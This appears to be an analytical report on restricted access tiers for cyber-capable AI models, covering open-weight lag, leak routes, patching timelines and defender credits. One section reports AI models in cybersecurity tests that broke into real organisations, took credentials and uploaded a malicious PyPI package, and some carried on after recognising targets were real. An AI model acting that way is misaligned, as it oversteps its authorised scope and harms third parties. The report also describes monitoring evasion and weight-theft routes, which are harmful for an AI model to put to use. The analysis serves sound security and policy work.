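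AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months also comes from measuring only two models in one month. Google alone released three Flash models in six weeks that summer, and Astra and Argon both came out later, so the lag may have grown or shrunk since then.

### What the lag means for a restricted tier

If the lag holds, a restricted tier can keep a capability exclusive only for a limited time. Based on AISI's range, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. Anthropic's forecast in June was slower, at 6 to 12 months before many other companies had models of that class. AISI's range could be too short for Mythos because it describes weaker models. The benefit of the exclusive period depends on how many flaws defenders find and patch before it ends.

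The lag also limits what the safeguards on public models can achieve. If Astra refuses to write an exploit for the criminal, he can use an open-weight model roughly as good as the best closed models were some months earlier. That model may work just as well for a simple flaw in a poorly maintained program, though the difference in ability may determine whether he succeeds against a hardened browser.

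The exclusive period would last longer if the gap widened, which could happen if closed developers used their strongest models to speed up their own research or if tighter access made distillation harder. It would also last longer if governments restricted open releases, or if developers kept their most capable models on their own servers and published only weaker ones. But a restriction in one country would have little effect if developers elsewhere continued to publish, and the two models AISI measured come from outside the countries where Glasswing and Daybreak began.

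### Open-weight models as defenders' tools

Defenders have good reasons to want open-weight models. A freelance penetration tester can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access as an individual, and Fairwind seems closed to her, but she can download an open-weight model without approval. A bank can search its unreleased code for flaws without sending the code to another company. A European utility doesn't have to worry that a US government letter will cut off its security tools halfway through a repair, as happened to Anthropic's foreign partners in June. The utility can also train the model further on its own unusual equipment, which few AI companies are likely to do for one customer.

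Flynn argues that smaller open-weight models might struggle with complex repairs and that defenders would have to build their own tools around them. This is a fair concern for a hospital with one administrator, who is unlikely to have time to set up a model, check its findings and test its patches. But Google is selling the alternative, and the argument is weaker for a security firm with skilled engineers. Such a firm could also build a product on an open-weight model and sell it to hospitals without the permission that Anthropic's rules would require. Google says it will work with leaders of the open-weight community to balance open access with security.

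The same freedoms help criminals, and probably matter more to them. The bank has other ways to protect its code, such as customer-held logs, and the tester can try to qualify through a registered company. A criminal who uses a closed model risks leaving evidence and losing his account, and an open-weight model removes both risks. State intelligence services gain less, because they have the resources to develop their own tools or search for jailbreaks. Open-weight models add most to the abilities of people the closed programmes would turn away, including ransomware groups and competent testers who have no company, certificates or published CVE credit.

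## How access escapes from restricted tiers

Criminals who need a more capable model than the open-weight ones have to get access to a restricted model without its developer's approval. Outsiders gained such access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, though apparently not for criminal purposes.

### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported on 21 April, citing documents and a person familiar with the matter, that a handful of people in a private online forum had used the model regularly since 7 April. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating a report of access through one of its outside vendors. It had found no breach beyond the vendor's environment and no compromise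 of its own systems.

The group met on the chat service Discord, and one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used this member's login. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the group found the model by guessing its location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training start-up Mercor.

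The known harm is slight. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that the group did not use the model for cybersecurity. The group still had access after two weeks, when Bloomberg published its report, and none of these articles gives the date that access ended. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating but did not confirm the details, so most of the story depends on Bloomberg's source and documents.

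The group got in through a vendor that helps Anthropic develop its models, and apparently not through any of Glasswing's members, whom Anthropic had picked one by one. The admission rules for customers didn't apply to the vendor. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. This is a reasonable worry about large partners, even if this leak happened elsewhere. The case suggests that getting in took no great resources, but it is not evidence for Lindner's other conclusion, that China must already have breached the model.

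Other security practitioners criticised Anthropic for not detecting the group on its own. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), Jake Williams takes this failure as a sign that Anthropic was restricting the model more because it lacked computing capacity than for security. However, a company that believes its model is dangerous can still fail to protect it well.

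The group may also have been hard to detect. *Anthropic investigating claim of unauthorised access to Mythos AI tool*, Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of a BBC report, says its members reportedly avoided hacking tasks to make Anthropic less likely to notice them. Misuse monitoring checks for dangerous requests, so it misses an intruder who makes only harmless ones. Anthropic would have had a better chance of noticing a contractor's login used by several people or for work unrelated to the contract.

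### Six routes and their controls

Access can escape from a restricted tier in at least six ways. Developers have a control for each, but every control has a gap.

| Route | Main controls | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Physical security keys; credentials that expire quickly | A thief who takes over a session after the owner has logged in |
| Misuse by an approved person | Monitoring; a promise to attack only permitted systems | Whether the target's owner agreed |
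| A supplier or reseller passing access on | Separate approval for customer work; limits on who sees raw answers | Staff who run requests for outsiders or forward the answers |
| False identity | Identity documents, selfies, business registers | A genuine person or company acting for somebody else |
| Theft of the model's parameters, or weights | Encryption, isolated networks, limits on staff access | Everything the thief does with the copy |
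| Copying a model by training another on its answers | Detecting and banning accounts that collect answers in bulk | Many ordinary-looking accounts working together |

The Mythos Preview case combines two of these routes, because the contractor had genuine access and had it through a supplier.

Security keys stop most thieves who have only a password. But malware on the owner's laptop may be able to copy the browser cookie that keeps her logged in.

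Approved users can also misuse their own access. If a penetration tester attacks a system outside her contract, the developer may see the system's address in her prompts, but it can't check it against her contract. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm, when they apply, that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. For later tests, Anthropic has only that promise.

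When companies build a restricted model into what they sell, more people might misuse it. Axios reports that OpenAI lets companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build its Daybreak models into their products and services. Anthropic requires a named company officer to sign off on each product or service that a member offers to customers. This gives Anthropic someone to hold responsible, but a request that an employee makes as a favour to a friend may look just like one made for a client.

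An impostor can look for the access channel with the lightest checks. Anthropic says in its filing for a stock market listing that customer verification varies by channel, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In the same filing, Anthropic cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that manipulated Claude Code in September 2025 to attack roughly 30 targets, a few of them successfully. Anthropic didn't have tiers yet, so the group didn't have to get past them, but the case shows that state-backed attackers can obtain commercial AI tools. A state could also apply through a real company it controls, whose documents would all be genuine.

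Impostors could seek access by applying for jobs at an AI company, as well as by applying for accounts. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors that people might join the company under a false identity and that outsiders might pressure its employees. The company describes these as possibilities, not past events.

Stealing a restricted model's parameters would give the most complete access, because the thief could run the model as freely as an open-weight one. Anthropic's public model, Fable, has the same parameters as its restricted model, Mythos, so anyone who stole Fable's would have Mythos too. Anthropic therefore has to guard Fable as closely as Mythos.

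Attackers got into some of Anthropic's business systems in October through another company's software. Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026) reports that they reached sales, human resources and IT systems. Anthropic said the attackers did not reach model weights, source code or users' messages, and that it cut off access the same day.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no specific incident prompted the delay. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue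 and leave it behind competitors. Anthropic accepted those risks, so it probably doubts that its existing protection is good enough for the next model.

Copying a model by training on its answers takes longer than stealing it, and the copy is usually worse. Classifiers also make hacking ability harder to copy, because someone who trains a model on Fable's answers will collect very few exploits. But Anthropic attributes Mythos's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, and Fable's answers contain plenty of examples of both. A dishonest member of a less restricted tier could collect exploits as well, though it would have trouble sending a huge number of questions from a few accounts without being noticed.

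### When the model leaves its authorised scope

All six routes require a person to break the rules, but a model can also break them by itself. OpenAI's models did so in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that they exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet from a cybersecurity test, then compromised Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI itself was the user, so even a perfect identity check would not have stopped the attack.

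OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but an error in an environment involving the testing firm Irregular had left them connected.

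Hamit describes what each model did:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised that the system was probably real, but carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran the package. It collected credentials from a security company's malware scanner, and the model used them to get further into that company's systems.
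- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the system was real and had nothing to do with the exercise.

These tests differed from customers' typical work because the models ran without cyber safeguards and their instructions were wrong about the internet. But Red Team Access blocked nothing in Anthropic's own test, so an approved testing firm works with a nearly unguarded model. The firm's instructions can also be wrong. A tester whose client has a common name could easily give a model the kind of ambiguous target that Opus 4.7 had.

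Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than an alignment failure, which is a fault in what the model aims to do. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both its security and the models' conduct. It said the models had shown motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. By then the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection could not explain that case.

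Developers can train models to respect limits, and GPT-6 Cyber did very well on OpenAI's test of this. Testing firms can also restrict which addresses a model can reach, and Anthropic requires outbound network controls for Red Team Access. But a model can still do harm through a permitted address. A firm may well allow access to PyPI because its tools need packages from there. Unless the firm also blocked uploads, its controls would not have stopped Mythos 5.

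### Monitoring against confidentiality

Two of the organisations that Claude broke into did not notice until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic knew only because it had kept the transcripts. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* (Stan, 2026) describes a much larger search, which found four such evaluations, all built by the same outside partner.

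The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found it on 24 July. If Anthropic had kept these transcripts for only 30 days, its default for customers' use of Fable, it would probably have lost the evidence. It started looking only because of what had happened at OpenAI. Automated checks on live traffic mostly catch problems their designers anticipated, but investigators can search stored records later for new ones.

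Defenders have a strong reason not to want those records kept. When the image library's team asks a model about a crash, it sends source code and the file that triggers the flaw, and it may get back a working exploit. A developer that stores conversations like this from thousands of security teams will accumulate details of unpatched flaws in many companies' software. Because 90 days are usually allowed for a fix, a flaw could easily stay unpatched for the whole 30 days its record is stored. An intruder who copied the records could learn about these flaws, and obtain any working exploits, without access to the model.

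Anthropic says the intruders in October did not reach users' messages. But they got in through ordinary business software, so customers have to worry about every system their AI supplier connects to its network, as well as the servers that run the model.

With zero data retention, the developer no longer stores this collection of flaws, but it also loses evidence of what customers did. If an approved customer's agent attacks the wrong company, the developer can't reconstruct the attack from its own records, and the victim may not know it happened. Dishonest customers also have an obvious reason to request zero retention.

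Data retention may also cost a developer sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi lists Fable's data retention among several possible reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, along with unpopular Opus models and competition from Astra. The list doesn't show how much business the retention rule cost Anthropic. But if customers can get more privacy from a rival, a developer has a commercial reason to keep less data.

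Customer-held logs are a compromise. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Anthropic's version as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. If Anthropic learned of a new kind of failure, it could presumably add a check for it, but that check would cover only the previous 30 days.

Developers could also decide how much data to retain based on the type of work. A scan of a company's own source code can reveal many secret flaws and is unlikely to hurt outsiders, so developers have good reason to store little. An agent that attacks live systems can damage an outsider's network, and the outsider may need records of the attack to find out what happened. Anthropic's current retention exemption for Cyber Verification Program members depends instead on which organisation is asking and whether the work is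 internal.

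## Limiting misuse and equipping defenders: the arguments tested

A restricted tier can be worth having even if it sometimes leaks, as long as it delays most attackers and defenders use the time well. The case for tiers rests on four premises:

1. The restricted capability would help attackers materially.
2. Attackers cannot soon get it elsewhere.
3. The defenders who get access can find and fix flaws in the meantime.
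4. Screening admits more defenders than attackers.

If attackers would gain little, there is no reason to restrict access. If they can get the same help elsewhere, the restriction mostly hinders defenders. If nobody fixes the flaws, the delay achieves nothing. The fourth premise is too weak as stated, because it would probably be true even without screening.

### How much the models help attackers

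Cybercrime was profitable before these models existed. Anthropic estimated in April that it might cost the world around $500 billion a year. Stolen passwords and old, unpatched flaws are usually cheaper for attackers than zero-days. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Axios reported that some security experts thought many AI-found flaws were neither new nor easy to exploit.

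VulnCheck's count can't settle the matter, though, because it covers flaws that defenders found and reported, and an attacker who finds a zero-day has no reason to report it. Some of the reported flaws would also have been useful to ordinary criminals. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) describes one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that could forge certificates, which would let an attacker host a fake website for a bank or an email provider. The flaw has since been patched.

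If Schneier is right that Mythos is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, keeping it from the public does little to stop people finding flaws. The restriction is easier to justify for exploits. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits almost twice as often as Opus 5, although the test ran without the browser's sandbox. The first premise is therefore fairly strong for exploiting well-defended software but weak for finding ordinary bugs.

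### How long attackers have to wait

AISI's July estimate put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the gap in its 2025 tests as 6 to 10 months, so the gap has been shrinking and future waits may be shorter. But AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the wait for those capabilities may be longer.

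A four-month delay could be very useful to a company that can repair its software in three months and much less useful to one that needs a year, even though a critic can fairly call four months "soon". The second premise therefore has to be judged together with the third, by comparing the delay with the time repairs take.

### The head start in days

For a single flaw, the calculation is:

**time to spare = lag − (admission + scanning + checking + patching + installing)**

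The measurement starts when the developer releases the restricted model to its first users. If the result is negative, attackers get a comparable open-weight model before the fix reaches the people who need it.

Some of the inputs come from published sources. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks. Glasswing's second group waited 56 days after the launch for Anthropic even to announce the expansion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026), fixing a serious bug takes two weeks on average. Anthropic describes the usual practice as publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. The scanning and checking times below and the middle figure for patching are assumptions.

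| Days needed for | Quick defender | Middling defender | Slow defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 2 | 14 | 56 |
| Scanning | 14 | 30 | 30 |
| Checking and reporting | 7 | 14 | 30 |
| Patching | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| Installing | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| **Total** | **82** | **148** | **251** |
| To spare if the lag is 4 months (120 days) | 38 | −28 | −131 |
| To spare if the lag is 7 months (210 days) | 128 | 62 | −41 |

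The quick defender finishes in time under both estimates of the lag, but the slow defender doesn't finish in time under either. With a lag of ten months, the top of AISI's range for 2025, even the slow defender would have 49 days to spare. The 45 days for installation is the customary allowance. A hospital with one administrator could easily take longer, and a company that runs its software only on its own servers could take much less time.

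Restricted release still helps a defender who misses the deadline. If the developer had released the model to everyone on the first day, the slow defender would not have had to wait for admission and would have finished the fix in 195 days, but attackers would have had the model throughout. With a restricted release and a four-month lag, attackers have a comparable model for only the last 131 days of the repair, which is 64 fewer days of exposure.

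Compared with an open release, then, a defender gains a head start on its own code unless admission takes as long as the lag. If the lag is four months, an organisation that gets access after four months, or never, starts level with the attackers. It can still benefit from the fixes that Microsoft or the Linux maintainers made in the meantime.

The calculation leaves out the danger that a patch can itself reveal the flaw to attackers, putting anyone slow to install the patch at risk before any open-weight model catches up. The calculation also assumes that nobody steals the restricted model or finds a reliable jailbreak for its public version.

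### Why repair holds defenders back more than discovery

Large companies have hundreds or thousands of flaws to fix and can't work on them all at once. Suppose the mid-range defender has 1,000 serious flaws, repairs 50 at a time and finishes each batch in two weeks. Admission, scanning, checking and installing take 103 days in total. If attackers are four months behind, the company has 17 days left for repairs, enough for one batch of 50 flaws. If they are seven months behind, it has 107 days, enough for seven batches, or 350 flaws.

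A model that scanned twice as fast would free 15 days, enough for one more batch of repairs on either estimate. Doubling the number of repairs the company can do at once would bring the total to 100 or 700 flaws fixed, depending on the estimate. With the longer lag, the extra repair capacity would fix seven times as many additional flaws as the faster scanning.

The published totals also suggest that fixing vulnerabilities is slower than finding them. By October, Anthropic's partners and its own open-source scans had found about 134,500 vulnerabilities, and developers had released about 9,300 patches, or roughly 7%. That percentage could understate or overstate progress on repairs. Only about 33,000 of the flaws had so far been rated high or critical, and if every patch had fixed one of those, developers would have patched 28% of them. But a patch counts as soon as a developer releases it,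 even if most users never install it.

By 22 May, maintainers of open-source software had acknowledged 1,451 of the 1,596 reports but patched only 97, or 6%, according to The Decoder. By November they had released fixes for about 12% of the findings Anthropic had reported to them. Part of that increase may come from a change in counting. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered its total of reported findings in November because many duplicated its other findings.

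That explanation also weakens one of VulnCheck's criticisms. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to 1,670 between September and November, which VulnCheck took as confirmation that other people find and fix flaws first if reports wait too long. But many of the duplicates seem to have been Anthropic's own repeats. The warning about delays is still sensible, because attackers have more time to find a flaw if it stays in a queue for months.

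Someone has to check that a flaw is real before anyone can fix it. KIberblick quotes Anthropic as calling human review "the rate limiting step", and reports that the company had confirmed some flaws but lacked the capacity to report them. Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects, which maintainers can opt into, had flagged over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had checked about 6,000. Nearly 5,000 unchecked reports went to projects that had asked for them, so the maintainers had to check them.

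Maintainers also rate fewer flaws as serious than the model does. In one assessment that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A volunteer who has learned that many "critical" bugs are minor will reasonably take longer to open the next report. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, citing an "avalanche" of reports.

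Better checking of findings might get more flaws fixed. KIberblick, which runs a much smaller AI scanning service, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported in 15 projects. It attributes this to checking every finding and sending evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. The number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference in fix rates, because KIberblick averaged eight and Anthropic averages about seven and a half. However, KIberblick may have chosen more responsive projects, and it is reporting on its own success.

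Attackers can still find a usable flaw after defenders have fixed most of them. If defenders have fixed 90% of the flaws that an attacker's model can find, and the attacker picks ten at random, the chance that at least one is still unfixed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Defenders do better when an attack needs a chain of exploits, as it does against a modern browser, because fixing any flaw essential to the chain can stop the attack.

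The best reply to this pessimism is that the models can also help with repair. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release. If a company catches a flaw before release, maintainers don't have to read a report about it and customers don't have to install an update.

### Selecting by importance and admitting by verification

Anthropic and OpenAI publicly disagreed in April about how to choose which defenders get this help. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Glasswing began, its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios. But OpenAI's own rollout was gradual and did not yet include US government agencies.

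OpenAI later opened its programme to vetted federal, state and local government bodies. Gold's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* quotes Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, as saying that OpenAI did not want to be among the "sole determinants" of access or to reserve its tools for the "Fortune 50". Anthropic held that a more gradual, cautious rollout was needed to slow an arms race with hackers who use AI.

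Anthropic chose organisations whose software would do the most damage if attacked, while OpenAI checked whether applicants were honest and doing real security work. Choosing by importance makes sense when very few organisations can have access, and it leaves fewer accounts to guard. But an AI company can't know every piece of software that matters, and it has little reason to look for, say, a small supplier whose program runs in forty hospitals.

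Verification lets that supplier apply for access. But it also creates more accounts that a thief might take over, and it favours applicants with good paperwork. The people who pass may not be the ones whose repairs would protect the most users.

By the autumn the two companies' approaches had become much more similar. Anthropic now publishes criteria for its two lower tiers, while OpenAI reviews applicants for Daybreak Red and itself chose the first customers for GPT-6 Cyber. Both also reach smaller organisations through security firms. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced an expansion of its partner programme on 10 August, and Anthropic announced similar plans for Mythos 5 eleven days later.

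Both companies now verify large numbers of people for moderately risky work and select a few for the riskiest. OpenAI reached this arrangement by becoming more selective as its models became more dangerous, and Anthropic by becoming less selective as its safeguards improved. The April dispute therefore seems to have been partly about timing.

### Who is left out or slowed down

Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are dishonest. With no screening, the developer would admit 9,900 defenders and 100 attackers, so the fourth premise would already be true. Now suppose that screening turns away 90% of the dishonest applicants and 10% of the honest ones. It would keep out 90 attackers and 990 defenders, or 11 defenders for every attacker.

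These numbers are invented, but supporters of screening do have to prove that the attackers it keeps out would do more harm with the model than the rejected defenders would do good. If the model can build exploit chains against software that hospitals share, the harm from one attacker could easily outweigh the good done by 11 defenders. Screening is much harder to justify if the model only helps people confirm that a flaw is real. It also prevents less harm and blocks less good if rejected applicants can get nearly the same help from an open-weight model.

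Independent researchers have the clearest complaint. Anthropic lets them apply for Defense Access but reserves its upper tiers for organisations. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported in November that some researchers were also unhappy with Daybreak Blue, saying its limits left them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

The researchers have a point about exploits. In OpenAI's August test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2.0% of advanced requests under Blue, and an older model that tries to help with all of them could be more useful. The newer model may well be better for reviewing code or analysing malware, which Blue permits. The researchers can also download the same open-weight models as the attackers, if they can afford the hardware and have time to set them up. In that case Blue leaves them no worse equipped than the attackers,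 but without the lead that OpenAI promises defenders.

Restrictions can also hurt defenders during an attack. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models, according to Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio. Goller said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that Daybreak Blue fixed this gap. But it helps only people who have already joined. Anthropic aims to complete its quickest reviews in two days, and an intruder can do a lot of damage in that time, so a security team should apply before it needs the help.

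Anthropic's security controls and the second approval it requires for client work slow small firms in particular. Foreign applicants also depend on their own country's laws and on US government decisions, which they can't change by providing better evidence.

Open-source maintainers can also apply for Defense Access, but they lack time more than anything else. Access to Mythos might help a maintainer check the reports, though she would still have to read its answers in her spare time.

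### What the credits can buy

Both companies have offered defenders free use of their models. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for members to use Mythos Preview. Split equally among the 50 or so initial partners, the full amount would be about $2 million each. Several of those partners, such as Apple and Microsoft, could easily have paid for their own use. Once the credits ran out, members were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, roughly three times what Mythos 5.2 costs now.

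Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The cash was 4% of the value of the credits, but foundations can use cash to pay maintainers, which they can't do with credits.

In August Anthropic added the Defender Advantage Fund, with $35 million in credits for open-source security. According to Anthropic, the grants will pay for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways other projects can copy, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. The fund is better targeted than the first credits because it focuses on repair. It is starting with a few large pilot grants, so most small projects will have to wait.

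OpenAI's offer is far larger. In September, *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the company was offering cyber defenders $1 billion in credits. The Vanguard USA describes the money as support for professionals in the Daybreak programme who protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. The credits may therefore greatly help a water company that can't afford Daybreak, but presumably only if it is admitted to the programme.

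OpenAI's Linux project produced 948 working exploits for a reported $1.2 million. At the same cost, Anthropic's $35 million would pay for about 29 similar projects, which might produce some 27,000 more confirmed flaws. This estimate is rough because other software may be easier or harder than Linux, and OpenAI may not have counted its own computing at the price customers pay. Even so, credits spent mainly on discovery could make the backlog much longer.

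OpenAI's Patch the Planet, an initiative with the security firm Trail of Bits and others, addresses this problem more directly by helping open-source projects turn findings into fixes. OpenAI said more than 30 projects, including curl, Go and Python, had committed to take part by June. The number of fixes the projects' users have installed would be a better measure of its success than the number of projects or the value of the credits.

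### Whether restriction has reduced attacks

A rise or fall in attacks after April would not prove whether the tiers worked, because criminals change their methods for many reasons, open-weight models improved over the same months, and investigators usually can't tell which model helped write an exploit. VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws comes from outside the AI companies, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show why the number is low.

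A researcher could learn more by comparing software whose makers had early access to Mythos with similar software whose makers did not. If the restriction helped, attackers should have exploited fewer new zero-days in the first group once comparable open-weight models arrived. The groups would never match perfectly, because Anthropic chose partners for the importance of their software, and attackers choose targets for much the same reason. The researcher would also need to know when each partner got access and fixed its flaws, and partners mostly keep those dates private.

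The independent evidence on the lag and on open-source repairs supports the claim that defenders get some extra time, but casts doubt on how much of that time they can use. The evidence doesn't measure how many attacks the access tiers prevented.

### What the sellers gain from scarcity

When a company says that its model is too dangerous to sell, it also advertises the model. Schneier complained that the press had repeated Anthropic's claims about Mythos until they became common wisdom. Free credits also benefit the company, because partners who spend them build their tools and habits around its model, and some will become paying customers. The credits probably cost the company less than their face value, because it supplies them from its own computing capacity.

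Restricting access also has commercial drawbacks for the seller. Anthropic kept Mythos-class models out of general sale for two months while rivals competed for the same customers, and Fable's safeguards still annoy paying users. If Anthropic had only wanted scarcity, it would have had little reason to admit 150 more organisations in June and open applications in October. A cynic could answer that widening access is how a company turns publicity into revenue. Anthropic's conduct is consistent with both concern about misuse and commercial interest, so we can't tell from it which motive was stronger.

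The critics have commercial interests of their own. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and KIberblick runs a scanning service that benefits when Anthropic's reports seem careless. OpenAI was launching a competing product when it objected to picking winners. It also promised access for everyone who needs defending, a group that includes a very large number of potential customers.
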